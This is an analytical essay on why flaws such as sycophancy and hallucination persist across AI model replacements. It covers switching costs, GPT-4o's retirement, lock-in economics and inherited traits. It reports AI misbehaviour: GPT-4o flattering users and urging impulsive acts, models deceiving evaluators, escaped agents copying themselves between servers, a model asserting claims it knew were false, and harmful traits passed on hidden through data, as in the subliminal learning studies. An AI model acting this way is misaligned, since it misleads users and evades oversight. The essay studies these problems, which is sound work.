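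The result depends on deception increasing a program's computing power. If evaluators detect deception and reduce the program's computing power, deception makes a negative contribution, and by the same mathematics it falls to its minimum. Boudry believes this is the case today, since developers retrain models that behave deceptively. Müller and colleagues doubt that evaluators will keep catching deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling people, although programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

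Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out a great deal. Its AI systems do not communicate, compete strategically, form coalitions or respond to what people do. They cannot adjust how they design successors to suit the current population. They also cannot combine two designs or reuse parts of old ones, although people often merge models on Hugging Face. Every program takes exactly one generation to produce its successors, so the model can't show what happens when some AI systems go much longer than others between versions.

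### Where choice is weak

Developers' choices have little effect on a deployment if nobody there acts on them. In the simplest case, somebody writes a model's name into a program, the program works, and nobody looks at that line again. Like infrequent reviews, this delays a switch but doesn't cause the random switching back and forth between types that turnover bias requires.

Copied configurations are closer to biology. People often start a project by copying an old one, including its choice of model, and they might change the model when they do. Suppose one team's chatbot lasts for a year and other teams copy it ten times, while another chatbot lasts for ten years and is copied once a year. Each leaves ten copies over its lifetime. If one copier in 50 switches to a different model, the short-lived chatbot produces a changed copy every five years on average, and the long-lived one every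 fifty. These conditions match Verin and colleagues' model, in which both types reproduce equally over a lifetime but the slow type produces fewer mutants over the same period. The resemblance ends if copiers mostly switch to newer models, because the changes then go in one direction. It also ends when a hosted model is shut down, because every copy breaks at once. It could last longest among companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

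Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to recognise when such copying has become an evolutionary process. They would check a deployment for five things:

- whether it can create new copies of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or settings carry over to the copies
- whether anything changes them along the way
- whether rewards, tests or the market favour some variants over others
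- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud services

A chatbot that people copy by hand has most of these but cannot copy itself. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record where each prompt, memory and configuration came from, which would help trace a flaw to its source.

AI systems that select or design their successors weaken human choice but do not remove it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people set the tests, which measure skill at fixing bugs and solving programming problems. He is right that people set the criteria, but these tests select only for programming skill, so a version that also misleads its users would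 pass as easily as an honest one.

The risk is greater if an AI system also sets the selection criteria. A system that grades its successors by how closely they agree with its own answers would count a correction of its own error as a mistake. Selection would then preserve the flaw, however many successors the system designed.

Asking whether a warning could help separates cases where someone fails to act from cases where nobody is choosing. Many of the projects in Kim's study kept a retired model until after its shutdown, but somebody changed the code once requests began to fail. Someone had been able to make that change all along, and an earlier reminder or a firmer deadline might have worked. A warning would do nothing about escaped agents that copied themselves from server to server, because nobody would be in a position to act on it. It would also do nothing about a forgotten server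 that still runs an open-weight model after the company that installed it has closed. This more ordinary case involves no evolution, and the model will go on answering requests until the hardware fails or someone stops paying for the electricity.

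## Why people keep a model they know to be flawed

A deployment's owner may know that its model is flawed, compare it with alternatives every month, and still keep it because the expense and effort of switching would outweigh the benefit. This is the main competing explanation to turnover bias for why flaws persist. It differs from turnover bias, which requires a shortage of potential replacements, because here replacements are available and people reject them.

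### When switching pays

The *switching cost* is what a user must spend or risk to move from one model version to another. A user who considers only their own costs and benefits should switch when

monthly gain × months of use > switching cost.

The gain from switching is the value of what the new model does better, minus the value lost where it does worse. The months of use end when the user would change models again anyway.

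Suppose a travel agency would gain $5,000 a month by switching its chatbot to a better model, but switching would cost $40,000 in rewritten prompts, tests and staff time. The switch would pay for itself after eight months. But if the agency plans to adopt an even better model due in six months, switching now would gain it only $30,000 before then. It should wait, even though it knows its current model is inferior.

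The switching cost should include only what an early switch adds to the agency's total spending. If $25,000 of the $40,000 pays for tests that the agency can use again in six months, switching twice costs $55,000, which is $15,000 more than waiting and switching once. The $30,000 gain then justifies switching now.

Frequent releases can also make people wait too long to switch. Suppose a new model comes out every three months, and each adds $2,500 to the monthly gain from switching to the latest one. An agency that switches only if the move will pay for itself before the next release would wait for the sixth new model, a year and a half later. Its switching costs and missed gains would average about $8,500 a month. If it moved to every third model instead, they would average about $6,900. The agency waits too long because it wrongly assumes it would have to switch again at the next release.

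### Harm to people outside the decision

The rule counts only the user's costs and gains. Suppose a company with the same costs and gains as the travel agency screens job applications with a model that wrongly rejects qualified people. The company's $5,000 monthly gain from switching includes the value of hiring good employees it now misses. But the applicants lose more, say $10,000 a month in total, and the new model would end this harm.

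Waiting six months is still $10,000 cheaper for the company than switching now. But switching now would gain the company and the applicants together $15,000 a month, or $90,000 over the six months, at a cost of $40,000. The company's sensible decision to wait therefore leaves them $50,000 worse off overall. In this example, waiting is the wrong choice for society if it harms outsiders by more than about $1,667 a month.

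The company would reach the same decision however often it reviewed the model, whereas more opportunities to switch would help if turnover bias were the cause.

### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Switching models carries the risk that the new one will fail at something the old one did well. Researchers call it a *negative flip* when the new model gets a task wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives examples from Qwen, a family of open-weight models. In one, Qwen2.5 was asked for the loudest animal on Earth and gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but the newer Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

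Negative flips can occur even when a model improves a great deal. Suppose the old model completes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one completes 90. The new model may complete 14 of the 20 tasks that the old one failed and fail 4 of the 80 that it completed, since 80 + 14 − 4 = 90. These two scores are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 10. Sheng and Lu express the negative flip rate as a share of the tasks that the old model got right, which here is 4/80, or 5%.

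The 4 tasks the new model breaks may matter more than the 14 it fixes. Staff have learned where the old model fails and check its work there, but they don't expect the new failures. If each fix saves $10 and each unexpected failure costs $50, switching to the more accurate model costs an extra $60 per 100 tasks.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) provided early evidence of such losses by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting characters around its code. A person copying the code could leave out these characters, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed. The June version, gpt-4-0613,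 then stayed in service for forty months.

Regressions remain common in recent models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question only if its success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower than the older model's and a statistical test ruled out chance as the likely cause. They compared each pair of models on each of three tests, making nine comparisons. In the six where the average score rose, the newer model was still reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models still made many mistakes.

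The newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a lower average score than GPT-5.5 on some tests, by 4.1 points on hard mathematics and 3.9 points on following instructions. Nearly all of the drop on the instruction test came from failures to follow the exact format, and with more lenient marking the score fell by only 0.04 points. The newer model also used 36% more tokens per request on the instruction test, and customers pay by the token.

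Careful testing adds to the work of switching models because a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Xu and Wu checked what they would have found if they had asked each question only once. They would have caught 87 of the 202 reliable regressions, along with 88 apparent regressions that the repeated trials didn't confirm, so about half of the regressions they saw would have been unreliable.

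People who keep an old model to avoid regressions also give up its successor's improvements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Switching from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the older model's correct judgments, while switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost only 6.7%. Switching back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments, which implies that someone who stays with Llama 3 gives up nearly four correct judgments for each one that upgrading would lose.

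For nearly all the model families in that study, one of the two wordings of the prompt also led to much higher regression rates than the other. In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave a related reason for not rushing to withdraw an older model, o3-mini. He said that developers cannot prevent regressions for every use, especially if customers have tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Customers who have adapted more closely to the old model have more work to redo. Some training methods reduce regressions, but customers still have to check for those that remain.

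Besides causing regressions, replacing a model can take work and raise costs. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) advises website owners whose plugins use GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or the smaller versions of either. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token. But by default it reasons before answering, which can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older plugins. Owners may also have to search their website's database for the old model's name, because many plugins store it there.

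Customers who fine-tuned one of these models have more to lose, because their own versions will stop working on the same day. They can't simply repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model, since OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on January 6, 2027. For regulated products, switching models may also require a new approval.

### How GPT-4o stayed in service

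Most people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT faced none of these technical obstacles. They could switch to another model with a click, but some fought to keep GPT-4o.

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from its launch on May 13, 2024 to August 7, 2025. Many people used it without really choosing it. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) blames a confusing menu of models for many users staying with the default and missing a year of improvements.

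GPT-4o's best-known flaw, *sycophancy* (trying too hard to please), became obvious after OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made it noticeably worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

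Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company went with the users' response and released the update. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

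Restoring the previous version didn't remove all of GPT-4o's problems. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in November, alleging that OpenAI had released the model despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death in its court response.

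When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice, although developers could still use it through the API. After a day of complaints, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available to all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

After GPT-4o returned, people who selected it sometimes got a different model. Wu recounts that in September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of which one the user had selected. This allowed OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available while using it less in the conversations where its flaws were most dangerous.

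On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

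Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the latest version. Wu notes that OpenAI never released the model behind the name chatgpt-4o-latest as a dated version, so after that name stopped working on February 17, the newest version left was from November 2024. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last two versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, giving customers three months' notice instead of the usual six. Its policy allows a faster shutdown for safety or compliance reasons, but Digital Matters points out that OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement.

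OpenAI released several newer models while GPT-4o was the default, so a shortage of replacements can't explain its long service. Its default status seems to have mattered more to most users than loyalty did, since hardly anyone used it once they had to select it. A small, determined group still got OpenAI to keep it in ChatGPT for another six months.

### Whether users wanted the flaw

A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the model's flaw, which was that it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If he is right, this flaw was why these users wanted to keep the model.

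Wu's study of the campaign gives some idea of what its supporters wanted. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified the posts with GPT-4o mini. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
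|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

About 54% of these posts mentioned the relationship, the style of responses or both. These qualities are close to what critics objected to, but not identical. Wu's categories don't show whether a person who praised GPT-4o's warmth valued kind words after a bad day or agreement with a bad plan.

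Other users had practical reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some professionals had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around it, so its removal meant they had to adapt to another model. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and both studies cover people who joined a public campaign, not typical users.

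People have also campaigned for models with much less of a reputation for flattery. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for GPT‑4.1 Access*, a programmer asks for GPT-4.1 back because it followed instructions more consistently than GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Another post, *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, asks for future models to preserve the way GPT-5.1 behaved as an assistant. Protest alone therefore can't show that a model is manipulative, because people would also protest at losing a model that was simply good.

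But there is direct evidence that some people like sycophancy or dislike its remedies. In OpenAI's trial of the April update, users seemed to like the version that the company soon had to withdraw. Fortune reports that GPT-4o's supporters later objected to GPT-5.2 partly because of its added guardrails. OpenAI had designed these to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship that some users had formed with GPT-4o.

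*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that theories of attachment could explain the campaign as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too simple, since users complained in more than a quarter of the reasoned posts in Wu's study that no other model could do the same job. To help settle the question, researchers could give people two equally warm versions of a model, only one of which corrects their mistakes, and see which one they keep.

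The reason people keep a flawed model affects which remedies could work. If they keep it because their prompts depend on it, making it easier to switch will help them move. If they like the flaw, switching would leave them worse off each month, so they will stay even if it takes no effort to switch.

### Lock-in and its critics

*Lock-in* is the continued use of a flawed model even though a better one is available, because the people who decide would lose by switching. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often technologies become locked in, and the historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) started much of that debate. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time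 work.

W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how chance could start this process. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points. They arrive in random order, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. If B happens to get more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer A will choose B, and its lead can only grow. One technology eventually gets such a lead, but it may not be the one that would have served people better in the long run. Unlike turnover bias, which needs repeated takeovers in both directions, this process ends with one winner.

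Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied a coordination problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). Suppose that two teams in a company share a library of prompts. Each gains $3,000 if both switch models, but loses $2,000 if it switches alone. If a team thinks the other will follow with probability p, it should switch only if 3,000p exceeds 2,000(1 − p), which means p must be above 40%. If both teams put the probability below 40%, neither switches, although both would gain if they switched together. In a 1986 paper, Farrell and Saloner showed that announcing a product in advance can affect which technology wins, because some buyers wait for it.

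The value of an AI model depends less on other users than the value of a keyboard does. A travel agency gains little from other agencies' use of the same model, apart from shared advice and compatible tools. Most lock-in therefore probably comes from each user's own switching costs. Wu cites Chen and Hitt (2002), who found that switching costs varied widely between online stockbrokers, and Engels (2016), who argued that people can become stuck with an online service if they can't take their data with them.

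Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's main example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the evidence for Dvorak's superiority weak and noted that August Dvorak seemed to have been involved in the Navy tests. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. They also argued that inferior standards should rarely persist when the gains from switching exceed the costs, because somebody can make money by helping people switch, for example with discounts or free training. If the costs exceed the gains, keeping the old technology isn't a mistake.

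This is a good objection for flaws that mainly annoy users or cost them money. A developer that sells a cheaper or less wordy model has a strong incentive to make switching easy. OpenAI, for instance, tells customers that its coding tool, Codex, can migrate their projects to the recommended replacement. Heavy users in Vercel's data also switched quickly, which fits the objection.

The objection is much weaker when outsiders bear the harm. In the job-screening example, an early switch would save the applicants $60,000, and a payment of just over $10,000 would persuade the company to make it. But the applicants don't know one another, and many don't know that a model rejected them. They can't easily raise the money, and no developer can charge them for a fairer model.

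The objection also doesn't work well for flaws that users enjoy. A developer that makes its model less flattering may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if honest advice would serve those customers better. OpenAI agreed within about a day to restore GPT-4o because paying customers demanded it. People harmed because someone else followed a sycophantic model's advice can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription.

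## Flaws that pass from a model to its replacement

Sycophancy has persisted through many changes of model. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues then studied sycophancy in five AI assistants. Anthropic has since retired the two Claude models in that study, but its newer models are sycophantic too.

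Such a flaw may belong to a *lineage*, meaning a model and the models derived from it or trained on its outputs. It may also come from the way developers train models in general, in which case it can appear in models with no common ancestor.

### Sycophancy has barely changed

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, the researchers wrote two opening messages in which the user leaned towards opposite choices. A Claude model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. A model that ignored the leaning would give the same arguments both times, so on average half of them would support the user. All 102 models gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones.

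A few early models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is too little to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 averaged 64.3%, or 14.3 points above neutral. At 0.24 points a year, that excess would take 60 years to disappear. The estimate is uncertain enough that the share could instead be falling by about 1.8 points a year, which would eliminate the excess in eight years, or rising by about 1.3 points a year.

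Two details of the method could hide a small trend. In 27% of cases the judge found no arguments on either side, and the researchers counted these as neutral, which makes the models look more alike. They also had to change judges partway through because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its API.

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. One of the eight also served as the judge, scoring every reply from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with something false or harmful). Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, 2.5 Flash 1.71 and 3.0 Flash 1.53, so the newest of the three was slightly worse than the oldest. The judge itself got the lowest (least sycophantic) score. A judge from another developer agreed with most of its verdicts, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

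Keough also found that a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. So a remedy was available for every generation he tested, but each new generation still needed it.

Anthropic reports more progress. It describes Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, finds less sycophancy than in earlier models. The card's tests check for excessive praise, agreement or apology in simulated conversations, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* mainly examines which arguments a model brings up. A model could stop praising users and still give them mostly arguments that support their plans. But this difference can't fully explain why the results differ, because the 102-model comparison also rated flattery and agreement and found no significant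 trend in either.

### False statements have a more mixed record

A *hallucination* is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. Aigazine reports OpenAI's figures for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The rate of incorrect claims rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell below GPT-5's rate with GPT-5.2. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a modest improvement in how honestly Claude models respond to questions with a false premise.

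*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a test of factual knowledge, shows a much larger change. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, including refusals. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines the other 15, its rate is 5/20, or 25%. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have a rate of about 4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate of about 50% on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have had little effect on the rate, which excludes correct answers.

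| Measure | Versions, oldest first | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score, from 1 (best) to 5 | Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 Flash | 1.43, 1.71, 1.53 |
| Incorrect claims | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking | 1.1%, 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking | 7.3%, 8.8%, 5.8% |
| Honest replies to false premises | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview | 76%, 80% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 4 Carbon | about 50%, 4% (newer test version) |

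Faster replacement reduces a flaw only if each new model has less of it than the last. If each replacement removes a share k of the flaw, then (1 − k)^n of it remains after n replacements. With k = 10%, yearly replacement leaves 90% of the flaw after one year, while replacement every two months leaves 53%. If k is zero, all of the flaw remains, however often the developer releases a new model.

### How a new model acquires an old flaw

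Flaws pass most directly through a shared base model. Developers often make a new version by training an existing model further, and whatever this training doesn't change stays in the weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model as inheriting some of its parent's knowledge and losing the rest. The paper uses this to test whether one model descends from another, which could help trace a defect to the base model where it began.

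A flaw can also pass through a model's outputs. If a developer trains a new model on an old model's flattering answers, the new model learns to flatter by imitating them. Deleting those answers may not prevent this, because Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass through outputs that seem unrelated to it.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After checking that the lists contained only numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

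A harmful trait passed on in the same way. The researchers took a model that gave harmful answers after training on insecure computer code, and had it generate numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but student models trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. Student models trained on numbers from normal models did so less than 1% of the time.

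The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If both models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student may then pick up the teacher's other traits, whatever the outputs are about.

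According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Schrodi and colleagues, who found it in Gemma, also found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. If that is right, hidden transmission may be rare when a developer trains a model in full. It is hard to check whether LoRA explains the OpenAI results because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

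Developers train new models on the outputs of other models. Anthropic says the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included synthetic data from other models, along with public web pages and public and private datasets. This list of sources doesn't show how much of any flaw came from the synthetic data.

Reused training data can reproduce a flaw in a new model that never learned from the old model's output. If a popular dataset gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, every model trained on it may repeat the error, even if the models come from different developers. AI-generated web pages make this route hard to distinguish from the previous one, because a new model may learn an old model's mistakes from text that its developer believes a person wrote.

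An old model can also answer in place of its replacement. When safeguards block Fable 5.1 from handling a request, a less capable model can take over the conversation. Anthropic tested this with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the substitutes and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures. Users who had moved to the new model would then encounter the old model's flaws without having chosen to use the old model.

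### The same incentives produce the same flaws

Two unrelated models can develop the same flaw if their developers reward the same behaviour. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens with false statements. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so admitting ignorance never improves its expected score. If a wrong answer cost one point, guessing would raise the model's average score only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

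The choice of score can change how Claude models compare. Mythos 5.1 attempted more questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy was higher, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. *Behold Mythos!* reports a similar imbalance in Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy but only fifteenth for avoiding false answers.

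The incentive for sycophancy comes partly from people's ratings, since Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But people don't seem to want ever more sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also tested chatbots with two levels of sycophancy on 1,510 American adults, who rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were slightly less likely to want to use it again. The researchers suggest that developers may already be matching the level users like. This would explain why sycophancy has neither grown nor gone away, since each new model would end up near the same level even if its developer started from scratch.

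Shared data and incentives should also make different developers' models fail in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and the models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and so did larger, more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

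Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers seem plausible to any reader, so it doesn't prove that the models inherited their errors from a common source. But the agreement still makes switching developers less effective as a remedy. If a company checks one model's answers by asking another, the check would miss about 60 of every 100 questions that both get wrong.

### Founder effects among open models

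In biology, a *founder effect* occurs when a new population descends from a few individuals, whose traits then become common whether or not they are useful. Cebrian (2026) looked for the same pattern on Hugging Face in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, using the records from which Laufer and colleagues drew their family trees. He tracked models' ability to work with images as well as text.

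Text models seldom gained the ability to handle images through ordinary fine-tuning. It happened in only 50 (0.2%) of 22,928 recorded cases. Once a model had the ability, its descendants usually kept it. Of 1,063 fine-tuned models with the ability, 1,005 (94.5%) had a parent that had it too. The most popular parent accounted for 28% of the recorded links between image-capable parents and children, and the top three accounted for 49%.

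If the most popular parent had a flaw that fine-tuning left in place, more than a quarter of these descendants would have inherited it, even if the parent was popular for unrelated reasons. But Cebrian did not measure flaws, and the 94.5% figure is not an estimate of how often they pass on. Fine-tuning can easily make a model more or less sycophantic, whereas it usually can't enable a model to handle images without an added component. Even the ability to handle images wasn't always passed on, since about a third of the fine-tuned children of image-capable models were labeled for some other task.

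The records are also incomplete. About 60% of image-capable models have no recorded parent, and some of these probably descend from models that their developers didn't name. The labels describe a model's purpose but don't measure its performance.

### Are flaws rarer where replacement is faster?

By 新智元's count, OpenAI and Anthropic launched major models about four times as often in 2026 as in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the 102-model comparison found no significant decline in sycophancy. If slow turnover were the main reason that flaws persist, they should be rarest where developers replace models fastest, and sycophancy doesn't fit this prediction.

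The comparison covers the models that developers launched, not the ones that people used, but the difference hardly matters here. If every new model is sycophantic, so is every model in service, however long each one is used. Faster replacement could still make the flaw less severe, but only if newer models were less sycophantic than older ones.

Google and Anthropic release models at almost the same speed, but their latest models differ greatly in how often they give false answers. Google plans to move users of Gemini 4 Argon to a newer model after 63 days, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared 69 days after the release of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 answers about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 4%, can answer at most 4 wrongly. Release speed can't account for this threefold difference.

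Comparing different flaws in the same pair of models is better still, because it holds the developer and the timing constant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and their successors 84 days later. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than Mythos 5, but it gave wrong answers more often and was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it had identified as false when its instructions called for it. The interval was the same for all these flaws, so something else must explain why some improved and others got worse. What the developer rewarded in training is a likely explanation.

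Turnover could still play a smaller role. Companies that release models quickly also tend to have more money for testing, which could make fast replacement look more effective than it is. Fast releases may also look less effective because each contains less new work. If a team can remove 10% of a flaw in a year, twelve monthly releases would each remove about 0.9%, for the same total as one yearly release. Developers may also replace a model early because it is flawed, which would link short service lives to more flaws.

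Model names also make flaws harder to track, because one name can refer to more than one version. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, it introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol there but kept the July version in Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could belong to either version. A proper test would run the same questions on dated versions and check whether flaws in a given developer's models decline faster when the developer replaces its models faster.

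### From short service lives to long-term lock-in

A belief or value can outlast any one model if each model passes it on to its replacement. Researchers sometimes call this lock-in too, but it differs from one user's decision to keep a flawed model. *Long-term lock-in* here means that a society can no longer change some belief, value or institution, or can do so only with great difficulty.

Qiu, He and colleagues describe one way this could begin in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). Models learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat them to users, who become more confident in those beliefs and express them in their own writing. The next models then learn from that writing. They simulated this process with language-model agents and also studied records of real conversations with GPT models, in which the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed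 lower. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but the drop could also have come from new versions attracting different users or new kinds of task.

Some arithmetic shows what the loop requires. Suppose 70% of people believe a false claim, and in each round evidence persuades 5% of the believers to give it up. Without AI, the share falls below half after seven rounds. Now suppose that each round begins with a new model, which always states the majority view, and that a fifth of all people adopt whatever it states. After the evidence has had its effect, the share of believers is

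0.95 × (0.8 × 70% + 20%) = 72.2%.

The share of people who believe the false claim then climbs towards 79% and stays there, even though a new model arrives every round. If the model had stated the claim to 70% of its users, matching what people believed, the share would have fallen just as it did without AI. The loop therefore sustains the false claim only if models exaggerate the majority view or people consult a model instead of the evidence. If most people had already rejected the claim when the first model arrived, the same loop would have eliminated it faster.

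*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides evidence that models influence people, which is one step of the loop. Participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, talked to a chatbot for a few minutes and then decided. The conversation brought the choices of people with opposite leanings about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together. In a separate survey, 82% of experts had expected the opposite.

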